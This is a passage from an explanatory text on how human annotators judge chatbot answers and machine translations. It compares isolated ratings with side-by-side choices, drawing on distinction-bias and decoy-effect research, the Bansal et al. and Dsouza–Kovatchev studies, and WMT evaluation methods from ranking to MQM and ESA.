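Comparison can also lead people to give too much weight to a difference. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, asked 249 students to imagine they were selling a book of their own poems on campus, and to rate from 1 to 9 how happy they would be with the sales. Some students saw all four possible sales figures, while others saw only one.

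| Copies sold | All four figures in view | One figure in view |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Going from 80 copies to 240 added 5.2 points when students could compare the figures and only 0.7 when they couldn't. Hsee and Zhang argue that people who see a single value mostly register whether it is good or bad, and have only a rough sense of how good. In joint evaluation, they notice each difference in degree. People who compare options therefore overestimate how much such a difference will matter to someone who sees only one, which Hsee and Zhang call distinction bias. The bias doesn't apply to the difference between good and bad, which is obvious even without a comparison. The students who compared the figures underestimated the gap between selling no copies and selling 80, putting it at 1.7 points instead of 5.0.

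The sales were imaginary, but Hsee and Zhang also ran an experiment with real experiences. They asked some students in China to choose whichever of two tasks would make other students happiest: writing about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate, or writing about a success while eating a 5-gram one. The other students would never hear of the alternative. Of the choosers, 65% picked the failure and the larger chocolate. But on a scale from −4 to +4, students who received that combination averaged −0.71, while those who received the success and the smaller chocolate averaged 2.41. The choosers had predicted the effect of the two memories fairly well, but they expected the larger chocolate to give much more pleasure than the smaller one, when it gave no more.

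An annotator may compare several outputs, but the eventual user will probably see only one. Correctness separates good answers from bad ones, while having seven examples instead of five, or slightly neater headings, is usually a difference of degree. Such small differences may not matter to the user, but an annotator who has to choose between two good answers must base the choice on one of them.

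Some differences of degree matter, and the bias depends on what people know. When Hsee and Zhang repeated the poem study with a professor's grades instead of sales, students gave almost the same answers whether they saw one grade or all four, because they already knew what each grade was worth. By the same reasoning, annotators who share a familiar standard should be less prone to the bias.

In *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of the experiments. The poem study replicated, but *Distinction Bias*, FORRT's entry in a database of replications, lists the overall outcome as mixed. The bias is therefore better established for imagined situations than for real ones.

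Showing outputs together can also shift their scores without changing their order. According to Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options*, products that people already consider better than average look less attractive in joint evaluation. Hsee and colleagues add that poor products look better. People probably compare a good product seen alone with an average one, so it looks less impressive beside another good product. A rating of 4 may therefore mean something different in joint and isolated evaluation. Translation researchers face the same problem when they show several translations at once.

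### What a third output can do

The experiments so far concern two options or a set of scenarios. When people choose from three or more options, the extra ones can affect how they choose between the first two, and consumer researchers have described three ways this happens.

In the attraction or decoy effect, people choose an option more often after the experimenter adds a similar but clearly worse one. Suppose output A is thorough but long, and output B is short but leaves out some details. A third output that is as long as A but less thorough is clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B, which gives annotators a reason to prefer A. In the compromise effect, people favour an option because it falls between the others. If the third output is much longer and more thorough than A, then A looks like the moderate choice. In the similarity effect, the new option takes votes from the one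 it resembles. If half of annotators prefer A to B and the third output is almost a copy of A, then A and the near copy may get 25% of the votes each and B 50%. B then wins even though no one has changed their mind about A and B.

All three break an assumption called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that preference between A and B doesn't depend on whether C is available. In terms of probabilities,

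P(A from {A, B}) / P(B from {A, B}) = P(A from {A, B, C}) / P(B from {A, B, C})

When researchers turn a choice from four responses into pairs, as in the dataset by Zhang and colleagues, they assume the annotator would also have preferred the chosen response to each of the others in a separate pairwise comparison.

Huber, Payne and Puto first reported the attraction effect in 1982. In a well-known later demonstration, from Simonson and Tversky's *Choice in Context* (1992), people could take $6 or an elegant pen, and 36% took the pen. When other people could also choose a less attractive pen, only 2% took it, but the share who took the elegant one rose to 46%. Under independence, the remaining 98% should have divided as before, and about 35% would have taken the elegant pen. The result also breaks a weaker rule, that adding an option can't increase the share of people who choose an existing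 one.

Researchers disagree about how often this happens outside carefully designed choices. Frederick, Lee and Baskin, in *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), found the effect when they described products with numbers, but generally not when people saw pictures or experienced one of the properties directly. Yang and Lynn reported in the same year that only 11 of their 91 attempts produced a reliable effect. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect occurs only when people notice that the decoy is worse than one option but not the other, and don't already strongly prefer one of the two main options.

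Both sides can be right, because they mainly disagree about how often those conditions hold. The conditions probably hold less often in preference data than in a table of prices and quality ratings. An annotator has to read three texts to find out that one is worse than another in every respect, and two outputs rarely differ in only one property. The similarity effect seems a more likely problem, since outputs sampled from one model are often nearly identical.

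*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) reports that adding a third option to the usual pairs changed the preference reversals between joint and separate evaluation. Results from showing raters two outputs together may therefore not carry over to longer lists.

### Which judgement to trust

The argument for side-by-side judgement is that it is better informed. Only someone who sees both ice creams knows which is larger. Hsee and colleagues also cite a study in which Frisch and Jones asked people about one decision that had turned out very well and one that had turned out very badly. The two decisions differed most in whether people had considered alternatives. This is weaker evidence, because people who regret a decision may remember it as more careless than it was.

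The extra information from a side-by-side view helps only if annotators can tell which value is better and the difference matters. Both conditions hold for the amount of ice cream. With the Severn, annotators can tell which figure for its length is right only after checking. Small differences in length or layout between two good answers may not matter, and distinction bias gives a reason to expect that annotators will give them too much weight.

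The argument against judging outputs side by side is that users normally receive only one answer. Hsee gives the example of a novelist who has written two versions of a book and asks a critic to read both. The critic may share the readers' tastes and still recommend the version they would enjoy less, because the critic compares the two versions while each reader sees only one. Chatbot users are mostly in the readers' position, though they can also compare answers by asking for another or putting the same question to a competing chatbot.

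However, a novel is mainly meant to be enjoyed, while an answer can please its reader and still do harm later. Someone may like the fluent answer about the Severn and copy the wrong length into a report. Hsee and colleagues apply their argument mainly to choices meant to give the best experience, and say it may fail when the experience doesn't reflect all of a choice's benefits and drawbacks.

Isolated ratings don't reproduce the user's position very well either. The user has a purpose and often background knowledge that the annotator usually lacks. The annotator also carries over a standard from outputs seen earlier in the session. Hsee and colleagues count a judgement as purely separate only if each person sees a single option, since someone who sees a second one later may remember the first. An annotator who rates two outputs for the same prompt an hour apart is therefore somewhere between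 separate and joint evaluation.

The better display therefore depends on what the annotator is judging. For facts, calculations and code, where a mistake matters whether or not the user notices it, showing outputs side by side can expose conflicts between them, which is useful if annotators have the time and means to resolve them. An annotator rating a single output can find similar conflicts by checking it against a reference answer. For tone, length and layout, the reaction of someone who sees only one output is closer to what the developer wants to know, and a clear side-by-side preference may exaggerate a difference users would hardly notice.

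Hsee and Zhang recommend that people choosing between options predict how each will feel by considering it as if it were the only one. An annotator could do this by scoring the first output before the second appears and then comparing the two. If the annotator then preferred the output with the lower score, the project manager could check whether the annotator had found a real error or only a more noticeable difference in style.

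## Chatbot responses rated alone and compared in pairs

Studies of dinner sets and job candidates show that separate and joint judgements can conflict, but they don't measure how often this happens with chatbot answers. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) ran the first large test of this in *Peering Through Preferences*. One group scored outputs one at a time from 1 to 7, and another group chose between the same outputs in pairs. The two groups' verdicts differed for 59% of pairs.

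Most of these disagreements involve a tie, nobody did both tasks, and two groups doing the same task would also have disagreed some of the time, so the result doesn't show that people contradict themselves more often than not.

### Ties and reversals

The outputs came from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot that Stanford researchers made by training Meta's LLaMA model on 52,000 instructions with answers. Bansal and colleagues gave it about 5,200 instructions and collected five outputs for each. From these they drew 500 pairs of outputs for people to judge. They hired 26 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Thirteen rated outputs one at a time, and the other 13 chose the better output in each pair. Both groups were asked to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as well as their own opinion. The workers comparing pairs could also call two outputs equal, with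 a note on the button to do so sparingly.

Four people judged each item, and the main analysis combined the answers of three of them. To compare the two formats, the researchers turned the scores into preferences. The output with the higher score won, and equal scores counted as a tie. The table shows the percentage of pairs with each combination of results.

| | Choosers: tie | Choosers: output 1 | Choosers: output 2 |
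|---|---|---|---|
| Scores: tie | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| Scores: output 1 higher | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Scores: output 2 higher | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

The two formats give the same result in 40.6% of pairs (13.3 + 13.1 + 14.2) and opposite winners in 14.2% (7.8 + 6.4). In the remaining 45%, one format gives a tie and the other a winner. Among pairs where both formats give a winner, the winners differ about a third of the time (14.2 out of 41.5), compared with half if they were chosen at random.

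Agreement is still poor. With this many ties and wins in each format, chance would produce agreement in about 33% of pairs, so kappa is (0.406 − 0.331) / (1 − 0.331), or about 0.11. A weighted kappa, which counts a reversal as worse than a tie in one format, is about 0.20. The scores from this experiment alone would have predicted the choices poorly.

Some of the ties are harmless, because two answers can get equal scores even when people prefer one of them, as happened with the two best egg answers. This could explain the 27.5% of pairs in which the scores tied but the choosers picked a winner. About 80% of the scores were above 4, which left little room to separate good answers. Rounding probably added more ties, because the researchers averaged the annotators' scores and rounded the results to whole numbers, so 5.67 and 6.33 both become 6.

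The opposite case, in which the scores differed but the choosers saw no difference, made up 17.5% of pairs. A coarse scale can't explain these pairs or the reversals, which together account for nearly a third of all pairs. The cause could be the display, having different people score and choose, or plain inconsistency.

Bansal and colleagues also ran both tasks on 42,000 pairs with GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Its scores and choices disagreed in 58% of pairs, almost the same rate as for people, but with more ties. Only 8.9% of pairs were reversals, 49.1% were a tie in one format only, and kappa works out at about 0.06. Some of the ties come from the method, because the researchers asked for each choice twice, with the outputs in both orders, and recorded a tie whenever the two answers differed. In a smaller test, GPT-4's scores and choices disagreed in 50% of pairs.

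### How much of the disagreement is noise

Isolating the effect of the change in format would require repeating the same format with new people to see how often the results changed. Bansal and colleagues didn't do this, but they did redo the comparison with four random selections of three annotators per item. The rate of disagreement between the two formats varied little, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. They conclude that the result doesn't depend on who did the annotating. But random errors would also produce a steady rate, so this doesn't show what caused the disagreement.

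Their more useful figure is how well a fourth chooser agreed with the majority of the other three. Agreement was 62.7%, with a full point for the same answer and half a point when only one side said "equal". Scoring the table above in the same way gives 40.6 + 45/2, or about 63%. So the choices of three people matched the scores of three others about as well as they matched the choice of one more person.

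The format may still have made a difference. One person's answer is noisier than the combined answer of three, so two groups of three choosers should have agreed on more than 62.7%. The change of format lowered agreement by the difference between their rate and 62.7%, but the size of that difference is unknown.

The scores were noisy too. One rater's score differed from the rounded average of three others by 1.08 points on average. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped, noise of that size would make the average scores of two equally good outputs differ by about three-quarters of a point. The average gap in the pairs that reversed was not much larger, at 1.28 points. Four of the 13 raters scored each output as a separate item, so different people could score the two outputs in a pair. If a strict group scored one output and a lenient group the other, their difference in leniency would look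 like a preference.

Other projects have measured how often repeated side-by-side judgments agree. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) describes a test in which trained in-house annotators and members of the public compared the same 209 pairs of responses, judging one response better than, the same as or worse than the other. The two groups gave the same answer for 70% of pairs and opposite answers for 4.5%. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT queries, then did so again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% when they had first called their preferred answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

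In Bansal's table, by comparison, the scores supported only about 40% of the choosers' clear preferences (27.3 out of 69.1). Some of the gap between 40% and 68% comes from the different people and from ties in the scores. The repeat study also selected pairs that differed substantially, which should make preferences easier to repeat. Noise seems to explain a large part of the 59%, but probably not all of it.

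The same person can give the same response different numerical scores. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM, a public dataset of scores for chatbot answers, for cases where one person had scored nearly identical exchanges more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers think people often have no real opinion about such a reply and give a number because the task requires one.

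### Scoring both outputs on one screen

In an appendix, Bansal and colleagues report a third condition, in which annotators saw both outputs together and scored each from 1 to 7. The researchers turned these scores into preferences, which differed from the preferences derived from isolated ratings in 58% of 500 pairs.

Only the display had changed, with the question and scale kept the same, yet the disagreement was almost as large as when the answer format changed too. Bansal and colleagues suggest that annotators attend to different qualities when they see two outputs together. This is the paper's best evidence that the display matters, but it has the same gap as the main result. If three new people had rated the outputs in isolation, their scores would also have disagreed with the original ones, and could have disagreed often because the scores were so noisy. The appendix also doesn't compare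 the joint ratings with the choices, which would have shown the effect of changing only the answer format.

A later dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), allows that comparison. It came from the NVIDIA team that went on to make HelpSteer3-Preference. Annotators saw two responses to a prompt, scored each from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, and then said which one they preferred and by how much. The difference between the two helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the stated preference. When the scores were equal, annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases.

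When the same people scored and compared responses on the same screen, their scores and choices nearly always agreed, and the choices were useful mainly for breaking ties. The 0.90 probably overstates the agreement, because someone who has just given one response a 4 and the other a 2 is unlikely to then prefer the one they gave a 2. The researchers had also filtered out disagreement. When the team later did the same for HelpSteer3-Preference, the weighted kappa between annotators' preferences rose from 0.49 to 0.84. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that the answer format alone caused many of the reversals in Bansal's data.

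### What the annotators said about their reasons

To find out why scores and choices differed, Bansal and colleagues asked some annotators to explain their answers for 50 instructions. According to the abstract, people gave denser responses higher scores but preferred accuracy when choosing between two. The analysis section reports nearly the opposite for its main example, where people choosing between two responses supposedly favoured one because it was dense, and people scoring it alone marked it down for the same reason.

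None of the annotators' comments on that example mention density, so they support neither account. The instruction required a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words that used the word "peeling" and named each of two people only once. One output was a question about which of the two was better at peeling oranges. The other was a long story about them sharing an orange, and it gave away the answer. Neither contained a blank. Two of the three choosers preferred the story, one because the other output was "kind of boring in comparison". The raters gave the story an average of 2 and the plain question a 4, because the story broke more of the rules.

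In another example, the task was to say what the video game series *Age of Empires* is, based on a supplied paragraph. One output summarised the paragraph, while the other copied it word for word until it hit the length limit. All three choosers preferred the copy, which they found more informative. The raters gave the copy an average of 4 and the summary an average of 5, but they disagreed about the copy, scoring it 2, 4 and 6.

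In both cases, the raters seem to have checked each output against the instruction, while the choosers mostly looked at what one output had that the other lacked. That would fit the evaluability hypothesis, since a detailed instruction gives raters a standard they otherwise lack. It would also mean the isolated ratings of the "peeling" outputs were the better judgements, because the choosers rewarded an output that had ignored the task. But these are a few hand-picked examples with three people on each side, and the researchers don't count how often each kind of reason came up. Choosers also don't appear to have favoured longer answers, since chosen and rejected outputs both averaged 49.5 words.

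Ratings and pairwise comparisons agreed when one answer was plainly wrong. For a question about Manchester United's leading goal scorer, one output named Wayne Rooney and the other named a "Sir Ralph Chapman" with 414 goals. All three annotators who compared the outputs chose Rooney, and the average ratings were 7 and 1. Across the whole human dataset, the average gap in ratings was 1.58 points when the two formats favored the same output and 1.28 when they favored different ones. Annotators comparing outputs were also more evenly split on the pairs where the formats disagreed. Disagreements between the formats are therefore more common when outputs are similar in quality, which is also when noise has the most influence.

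### Choosing the best of 64

Disagreement between labels matters less if models trained on them perform equally well. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, using labels from GPT-3.5 because they had too few from people. Alpaca then wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest. Judges compared these picks with answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the researchers counted a tie as half a win.

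When people judged the answers in pairs, a random Alpaca answer won 33.9% of the time. The reward model trained on scores raised this to 39.2%, and the one trained on choices raised it to 45.1%. When people instead scored each answer alone, training on choices no longer had an advantage, improving the win rate by 4.3 points compared with 5 points for training on scores.

Bansal and colleagues call this evaluation inconsistency and say that each evaluation format favours the reward model trained on the same format. For human judges, that is true in only one direction. With 553 instructions, each win rate has a margin of error of up to about four points, so 5 and 4.3 are indistinguishable. The 5.9-point lead under pairwise judging is larger, but not by enough to rule out luck comfortably, and it disappears when the evaluation format changes.

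The pattern is stronger with GPT-3.5 as the judge. In one test with a different type of reward model, the model trained on scores led by 47.7% to 42% when GPT-3.5 scored answers one at a time, and the model trained on choices led by 47.3% to 43.9% when GPT-3.5 compared pairs. One reward model had been trained to predict scores and the other to predict winners. To rule out this difference as the cause, the researchers turned the scores into pairs and trained both reward models to predict winners. The model trained on scores still led when GPT-3.5 scored answers, by 46% to 42%, and trailed when it compared pairs, by 45% to 47.3%. But GPT-3.5 both supplied the training feedback and judged the answers, so a reward model could do well by learning patterns in its feedback that appear in only one format. The human judges had no part in the training data, so their results are more interesting, although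 less clear-cut.

A developer who trains a model on pairwise choices and also uses them to measure progress may see an improvement that people who read one answer at a time would not notice.

### The same people doing both tasks

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same people do both tasks, whereas Bansal's experiment used different people for each. They took 720 prompts with two responses each from a public Anthropic dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. The annotators were 33 computer science students who had an hour of training but no definition of "quality". Each student scored responses one at a time from 1 to 5. At a different time, and with the items in a new order, the same student compared the same responses in pairs and chose the better one or said that neither was better. Two students judged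 each item.

Having the same student score both responses and compare them removes two causes of disagreement. A strict student scores both responses strictly, so the strictness cancels out when the scores are compared. A student who likes short answers likes them in both tasks. The remaining disagreement comes from the effect of the task and the student's own inconsistency. The design may also make the formats look more alike than they are, if students remember their first judgments.

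The study reports how often two verdicts matched and how often they were compatible, meaning that they matched or one of them was a tie. Subtracting the compatible share from 100% gives the share of reversals. The last row adds Bansal's human data for comparison.

| Verdicts compared | Same | Tie in one only | Opposite | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two students, both from scores | 54% | 32% | 14% | 0.38 |
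| Two students, both from choices | 59% | 22% | 19% | 0.40 |
| One student, scores against choices | 60% | 28% | 12% | 0.50 |
| Bansal: three raters against three choosers | 41% | 45% | 14% | 0.20 |

The students agreed with each other about as well when they scored responses one at a time as when they chose between two. Choosing between pairs produced fewer ties but more outright contradictions. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no sign that pairwise data are of higher quality, although developers often assume they are.

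The third row is the most informative. A student's scores matched the same student's choices slightly better than they matched another student's scores. Changing the person therefore affected the verdict at least as much as switching between scoring and choosing. This suggests that much of the conflict in Bansal's data came from having different people in each group. Other differences may also have contributed. Alpaca's outputs all came from one small model and may have been harder to tell apart.

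In the full data, agreement between the tasks is stronger than agreement within each one. Dsouza and Kovatchev say it is weaker, and that the tasks may measure different things. Agreement within a task is higher only after they remove the items on which two students were far apart in either task, which raises kappa to 0.61 for scores and 0.64 for choices, compared with 0.56 between tasks. Removing items because two students disagreed about them is bound to raise the agreement between students, but it has much less effect on how well a student's two verdicts match.

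Dsouza and Kovatchev's second argument is that the students disagreed about different items when scoring responses than when choosing between them. The amount of disagreement over an item's scores had a correlation of only 0.2 with the amount over which response to choose. The sets of items with large disagreements in each task overlapped by 0.25, on a scale where 1 means identical sets and chance would give somewhat more than 0.1. Dsouza and Kovatchev infer that how hard an item is to judge depends more on the task than on the item.

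This may be right, but two annotators per item are too few to show it. Disagreement between two people on an item is weak evidence that the next two would disagree, so even two rounds of the same task could produce mostly different lists of disputed items. Like Bansal's experiment, the study did not repeat the same task, so nobody can tell whether a kappa of 0.50 between tasks is low or about as high as a person's consistency allows.

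Experts judging Chinese paintings agreed with each other more when they compared works in pairs than when they scored them one at a time. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) also had the same people do both tasks. Fifteen experts, five for each type of painting, judged 150 works on qualities such as brush technique and composition. The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. *W* was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. The difference tended to be larger for more subjective qualities, such as artistic conception.

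On each quality, an expert gave a painting one score but compared it with about 24 others, so random errors in the comparisons had more chance to cancel out. A five-point scale also leaves many of the 50 paintings of each type tied. Zhao and colleagues say that the advantage remains when they use the same number of judgements from each task, so the extra comparisons are probably not the whole explanation. The result contradicts the student data less directly than it seems to, because it concerns rankings built from many comparisons by experts, while Dsouza and Kovatchev looked at single choices between two responses.

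Zhao and colleagues also wrongly describe Bansal's scores and choices as coming from the same annotators. They came from separate groups, so the error makes disagreement between people look like annotators contradicting themselves.

### Stronger models

Alpaca-7B is far weaker than today's chatbots, and nobody appears to have repeated Bansal's human experiment with a stronger model. If most answers are good, more scores will tie and the remaining differences will be smaller, so the formats should disagree more. But annotators may make fewer errors when the answers are coherent and follow the instruction, which would reduce disagreement. The three-day repeat in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used answers from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, and people still changed or dropped about a third of their preferences even though the format stayed the same.

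*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that all the AI judges it tested were inconsistent between scoring single answers and choosing between two, especially on hard pairs. *PersEvalBench* (2026) contains 403 pairs of responses in which one is known to be better because it makes appropriate use of what the chatbot knows about the user and the other doesn't. When five AI judges scored the responses one at a time, they gave the better one a higher score in 63% of pairs, the same score in 35.9%, and a lower score in about 1%. When they compared the two responses directly, they chose the better one in 89% of pairs and the worse one in 11%.

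## Machine translation: from ranking five outputs to scoring one, and back to pairs

The studies of chatbot answers don't show how much of the conflict between scores and choices comes from the display, because most of them also changed the annotators or the question. Machine translation offers more evidence. The organisers of the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) have used human judges since 2006, when it was still a workshop, and have changed the judging method several times.

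| From | Method | Translations on the screen | What annotators give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Fluency and adequacy | Five | Two scores from 1 to 5 for each translation |
| 2007 | Relative ranking | Five | An order from best to worst, with ties |
| 2016 | Direct assessment | One | A score from 0 to 100 |
| 2021 | Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) | One | Every error, with its category and severity |
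| 2024 | Error span annotation (ESA) | One | Every error, with its severity, then a score from 0 to 100 |

Only the 2016 change affected how many translations were on the screen. The other changes affected the annotators' task and, in some cases, who the annotators were.

### Scores used as rankings

*Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages* (Koehn and Monz, 2006) describes a 2006 evaluation in which members of the competing teams and other volunteers spent about 180 hours judging translations between English and French, German or Spanish. Each screen showed translations of one sentence by five randomly chosen systems. Annotators scored each translation for adequacy (how much of the original meaning it kept) and fluency. The organisers expected people to judge better if they could compare systems. They stopped at five because in early trials all the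 competing translations, up to 11 per screen, were often too much to take in.

Annotators rated the translations together and tended to use the scores as rankings. If one translation was perfect, another had slight flaws and a third had more, they were inclined to give 5, 4 and 3. If all three were muddled but one was somewhat better and one somewhat worse, they were inclined to give 4, 3 and 2. A 4 could therefore mean a good translation or the best of a bad set. Koehn and Monz corrected for this by subtracting each annotator's average score for the sentence, which turns both sets of scores into +1, 0 and −1. The corrected scores show which system did better on a sentence, but not how good any of the translations was.

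The following year, the organisers also asked for rankings directly. *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007) compared three tasks, each with up to five translations on the screen. More than 100 people took part.

| Task | Kappa between annotators | Kappa for one annotator's repeats | Average time per translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency score | 0.25 | 0.54 | 26 seconds for both scores |
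| Adequacy score | 0.23 | 0.47 | (included above) |
| Ranking whole sentences | 0.37 | 0.62 | 20 seconds |
| Ranking a highlighted phrase | 0.54 | 0.74 | 11 seconds |

Because the display stayed the same, this is a fairly clean test. Ranking sentences produced better agreement than scoring them, but part of the gain came from having fewer possible answers. When the researchers reduced the scores to the three results a ranking gives for each pair (better, worse or tied), kappa between annotators rose to 0.28 for fluency and 0.31 for adequacy, closer to the 0.37 for ranking. The time saved is also smaller than it looks, because the 26 seconds covered two scores. Agreement was highest for the phrases, but they were much shorter than the sentences, so they may have been easier to judge.

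*Further Meta-Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2008) reports that WMT then dropped the fluency and adequacy scores because scoring was too slow and inconsistent, but kept the ranking of five translations at a time.

### What went wrong with ranking five

*A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* (Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues, 2011) re-examined the 2010 rankings, mainly those for English–Czech. Annotators saw the original sentence, a human reference translation and the outputs of five randomly chosen systems. The organisers also entered the reference as a competitor, to catch people who clicked at random. Each ranking of five yields ten pairwise comparisons, and a system's official score was the share of its comparisons that it won or tied.

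How ties were counted could decide which system ranked higher. CU-Bojar, a system from Charles University, had an official score of 65.6%, compared with 62.1% for a commercial system called PC-Trans. But if only wins counted, PC-Trans led by 49.4% to 45.0%. CU-Bojar had tied in about 21% of its comparisons and PC-Trans in about 13%, probably because PC-Trans produced more distinctive translations. The official score could thus favour a group of similar systems that often tied with each other. Bojar and colleagues recommend leaving ties out and dividing wins by wins plus losses, which gives both systems about 57%.

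A system's score also depended on which systems it was compared with. Another Charles University system, CU-Tecto, appeared on the same screen as CU-Bojar in 81 rankings. CU-Tecto ranked above CU-Bojar in 46% of them and below it in 36%, yet its official score was 60.1%, lower than CU-Bojar's 65.6%. CU-Tecto may have been compared with stronger systems or on harder sentences on its other screens, or 81 rankings may be too few to trust.

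The reference was the strongest opponent, winning or tying about 96% of its comparisons. In the English–German data, systems that were compared with it more often tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.43. But the correlation was +0.34 for Spanish–English and only −0.11 across all language pairs, so how often systems were compared with the reference can't explain most of the odd results.

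This dependence on opponents comes from sampling and arithmetic, and it would arise even if annotators' opinion of two translations never changed when they saw others alongside them. A third option can also affect people's choices through decoy and compromise effects, but the 2010 rankings don't show whether that happened.

The official figures also overstated agreement. The average kappa between annotators was 0.49 when Bojar and colleagues pooled all language pairs, but this included comparisons with the reference, which are easy to agree on. Without them it was 0.44, and it fell to 0.40 when they estimated chance agreement from how often annotators actually declared ties. Agreement was reasonably high only for sentences of up to about ten words, but half of the sentences had 20 or more. In one case, two systems produced the same Czech sentence, and one annotator placed the two copies second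 and fifth in one ranking, then fifth and fourth in another.

Bojar and colleagues recommend showing fewer translations at once, at least for long sentences. However, a follow-up suggests that the number of translations on screen was only part of the problem. Six people, including the main author of each system, directly compared CU-Bojar's and CU-Tecto's translations of 63 sentences. They could prefer either one, or call both fine or both wrong. Kappa between pairs of annotators averaged 0.41, and all six gave the same answer for only 24% of the sentences. CU-Bojar received 125 votes and CU-Tecto 118. The two system authors disagreed partly because one was more tolerant and picked a winner in 15 cases where the other rejected both translations.

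Rankings may also fail to reflect how well a translation serves its purpose. Bojar and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read machine-translated passages and answered yes-or-no questions about them. The CU-Tecto system came first on this test but was among the lowest when a small group of annotators ranked translations of the same passages.

### Scoring one translation at a time

Direct assessment gives each translation its own score from 0 to 100, so there are no opponents or ties to account for. But the score also depends on how strict the annotator is and what they have recently read. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) cites research with non-expert online workers that concluded each translation needs at least 15 ratings.

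If one worker's score is typically 20 points away from a translation's true quality, the average of 15 independent scores will typically be about 5 points away, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of scores. Ranking whole systems requires fewer ratings per translation, since errors also average out over hundreds of sentences. Reward models learn from individual outputs, so they don't get this benefit, and few projects collect 15 ratings per output.

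Direct assessment had another problem. As systems improved, it sometimes ranked high-quality human translations below machine ones, according to Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*. More ratings would not have fixed this because the error was in the average, which suggests that annotators were consistently missing or undervaluing something.

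WMT responded with MQM, which, according to Song and colleagues, put more emphasis on expert annotators and on seeing each sentence in context. MQM annotators still see one translation at a time, so the failure of direct assessment is not clear evidence against judging outputs in isolation. The cause may have been the annotators, the missing context or a question they could answer without looking closely.

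An MQM annotator marks errors rather than giving a score. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) describes a standard list of possible errors, which a project can shorten or extend, and recommends three annotators per text. It puts the cost for all three at roughly one US dollar per segment (usually one sentence), though this varies a lot. In the version that Song and colleagues used, the score is the sum of the penalties: 5 points for most major errors, 1 for most minor ones, 0.1 for minor punctuation errors and 25 for gibberish. A lower score is better.

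In one example, from a Chinese news report about tourism in Singapore, a translation rendered the Covid epidemic literally as the "new crown epidemic", a major error, and also made a minor grammatical error. Together these added up to 6 points. Another translation had three minor errors, two of them in style, which added up to 3 points.

*Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports agreement between MQM annotators of about 0.58 for English–German and 0.41 for Chinese–English, significantly higher than for direct assessment. MQM also seems fairer to human translators. In the 2022 data that Riley and colleagues collected, the human translation came second of 15 entries for English–German and first of 13 for English–Chinese.

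Experts still disagree about where an error starts and ends, what kind it is and how severe. If one annotator calls an error major and another calls it minor, their penalties usually differ by a factor of five. ESA is meant to reduce this problem. Annotators mark errors and their severity but not their category, then score the translation themselves from 0 to 100 (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026, *Pearmut*). Song and colleagues warn that this score may bring back some subjectivity. In 2025, professional annotators used ESA for all but two of the language pairs with a human evaluation (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

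### The same annotator on separate screens

Showing two outputs together lets the annotator compare them and ensures that the same person judges both. Riley and colleagues tested how much having the same person judge both helps by itself, using MQM with one translation on the screen at a time.

If a strict annotator happens to receive most of one system's translations, that system will look worse than it is. To prevent this, Riley and colleagues give all systems' translations of a document to the same annotator, an arrangement they call pseudo-side-by-side. A strict annotator then lowers every system's score on that document by a similar amount.

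They had three professional translators annotate every translation of 181 documents. By drawing different subsets of these annotations, they simulated many smaller evaluations and checked how often two evaluations agreed. Their measure, stable ranking probability, is the chance that every statistically significant difference between systems in one evaluation goes in the same direction in another. They made a single reversal count as a failure because some systems differ so much in quality that almost any evaluation will rank them correctly.

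For English–German, the pseudo-side-by-side arrangement roughly doubled this probability compared with assigning translations at random. It also helped considerably for English–Chinese. Giving each annotator equal numbers of translations from every system, but not necessarily of the same documents, also helped a lot, though generally less. Differences in how strict annotators are therefore seem to explain much of the noise. The rest also depends on the document, for example when an annotator has firm views about style in one subject.

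This result is relevant to the chatbot experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which different people may have scored the two outputs of a pair. Anyone who collects isolated ratings can easily avoid that problem by sending all the outputs for a prompt to the same annotator, but the ratings are then no longer fully isolated, since the annotator may remember the other outputs. Riley and colleagues also point out that a more repeatable ranking could still be further from the true one.

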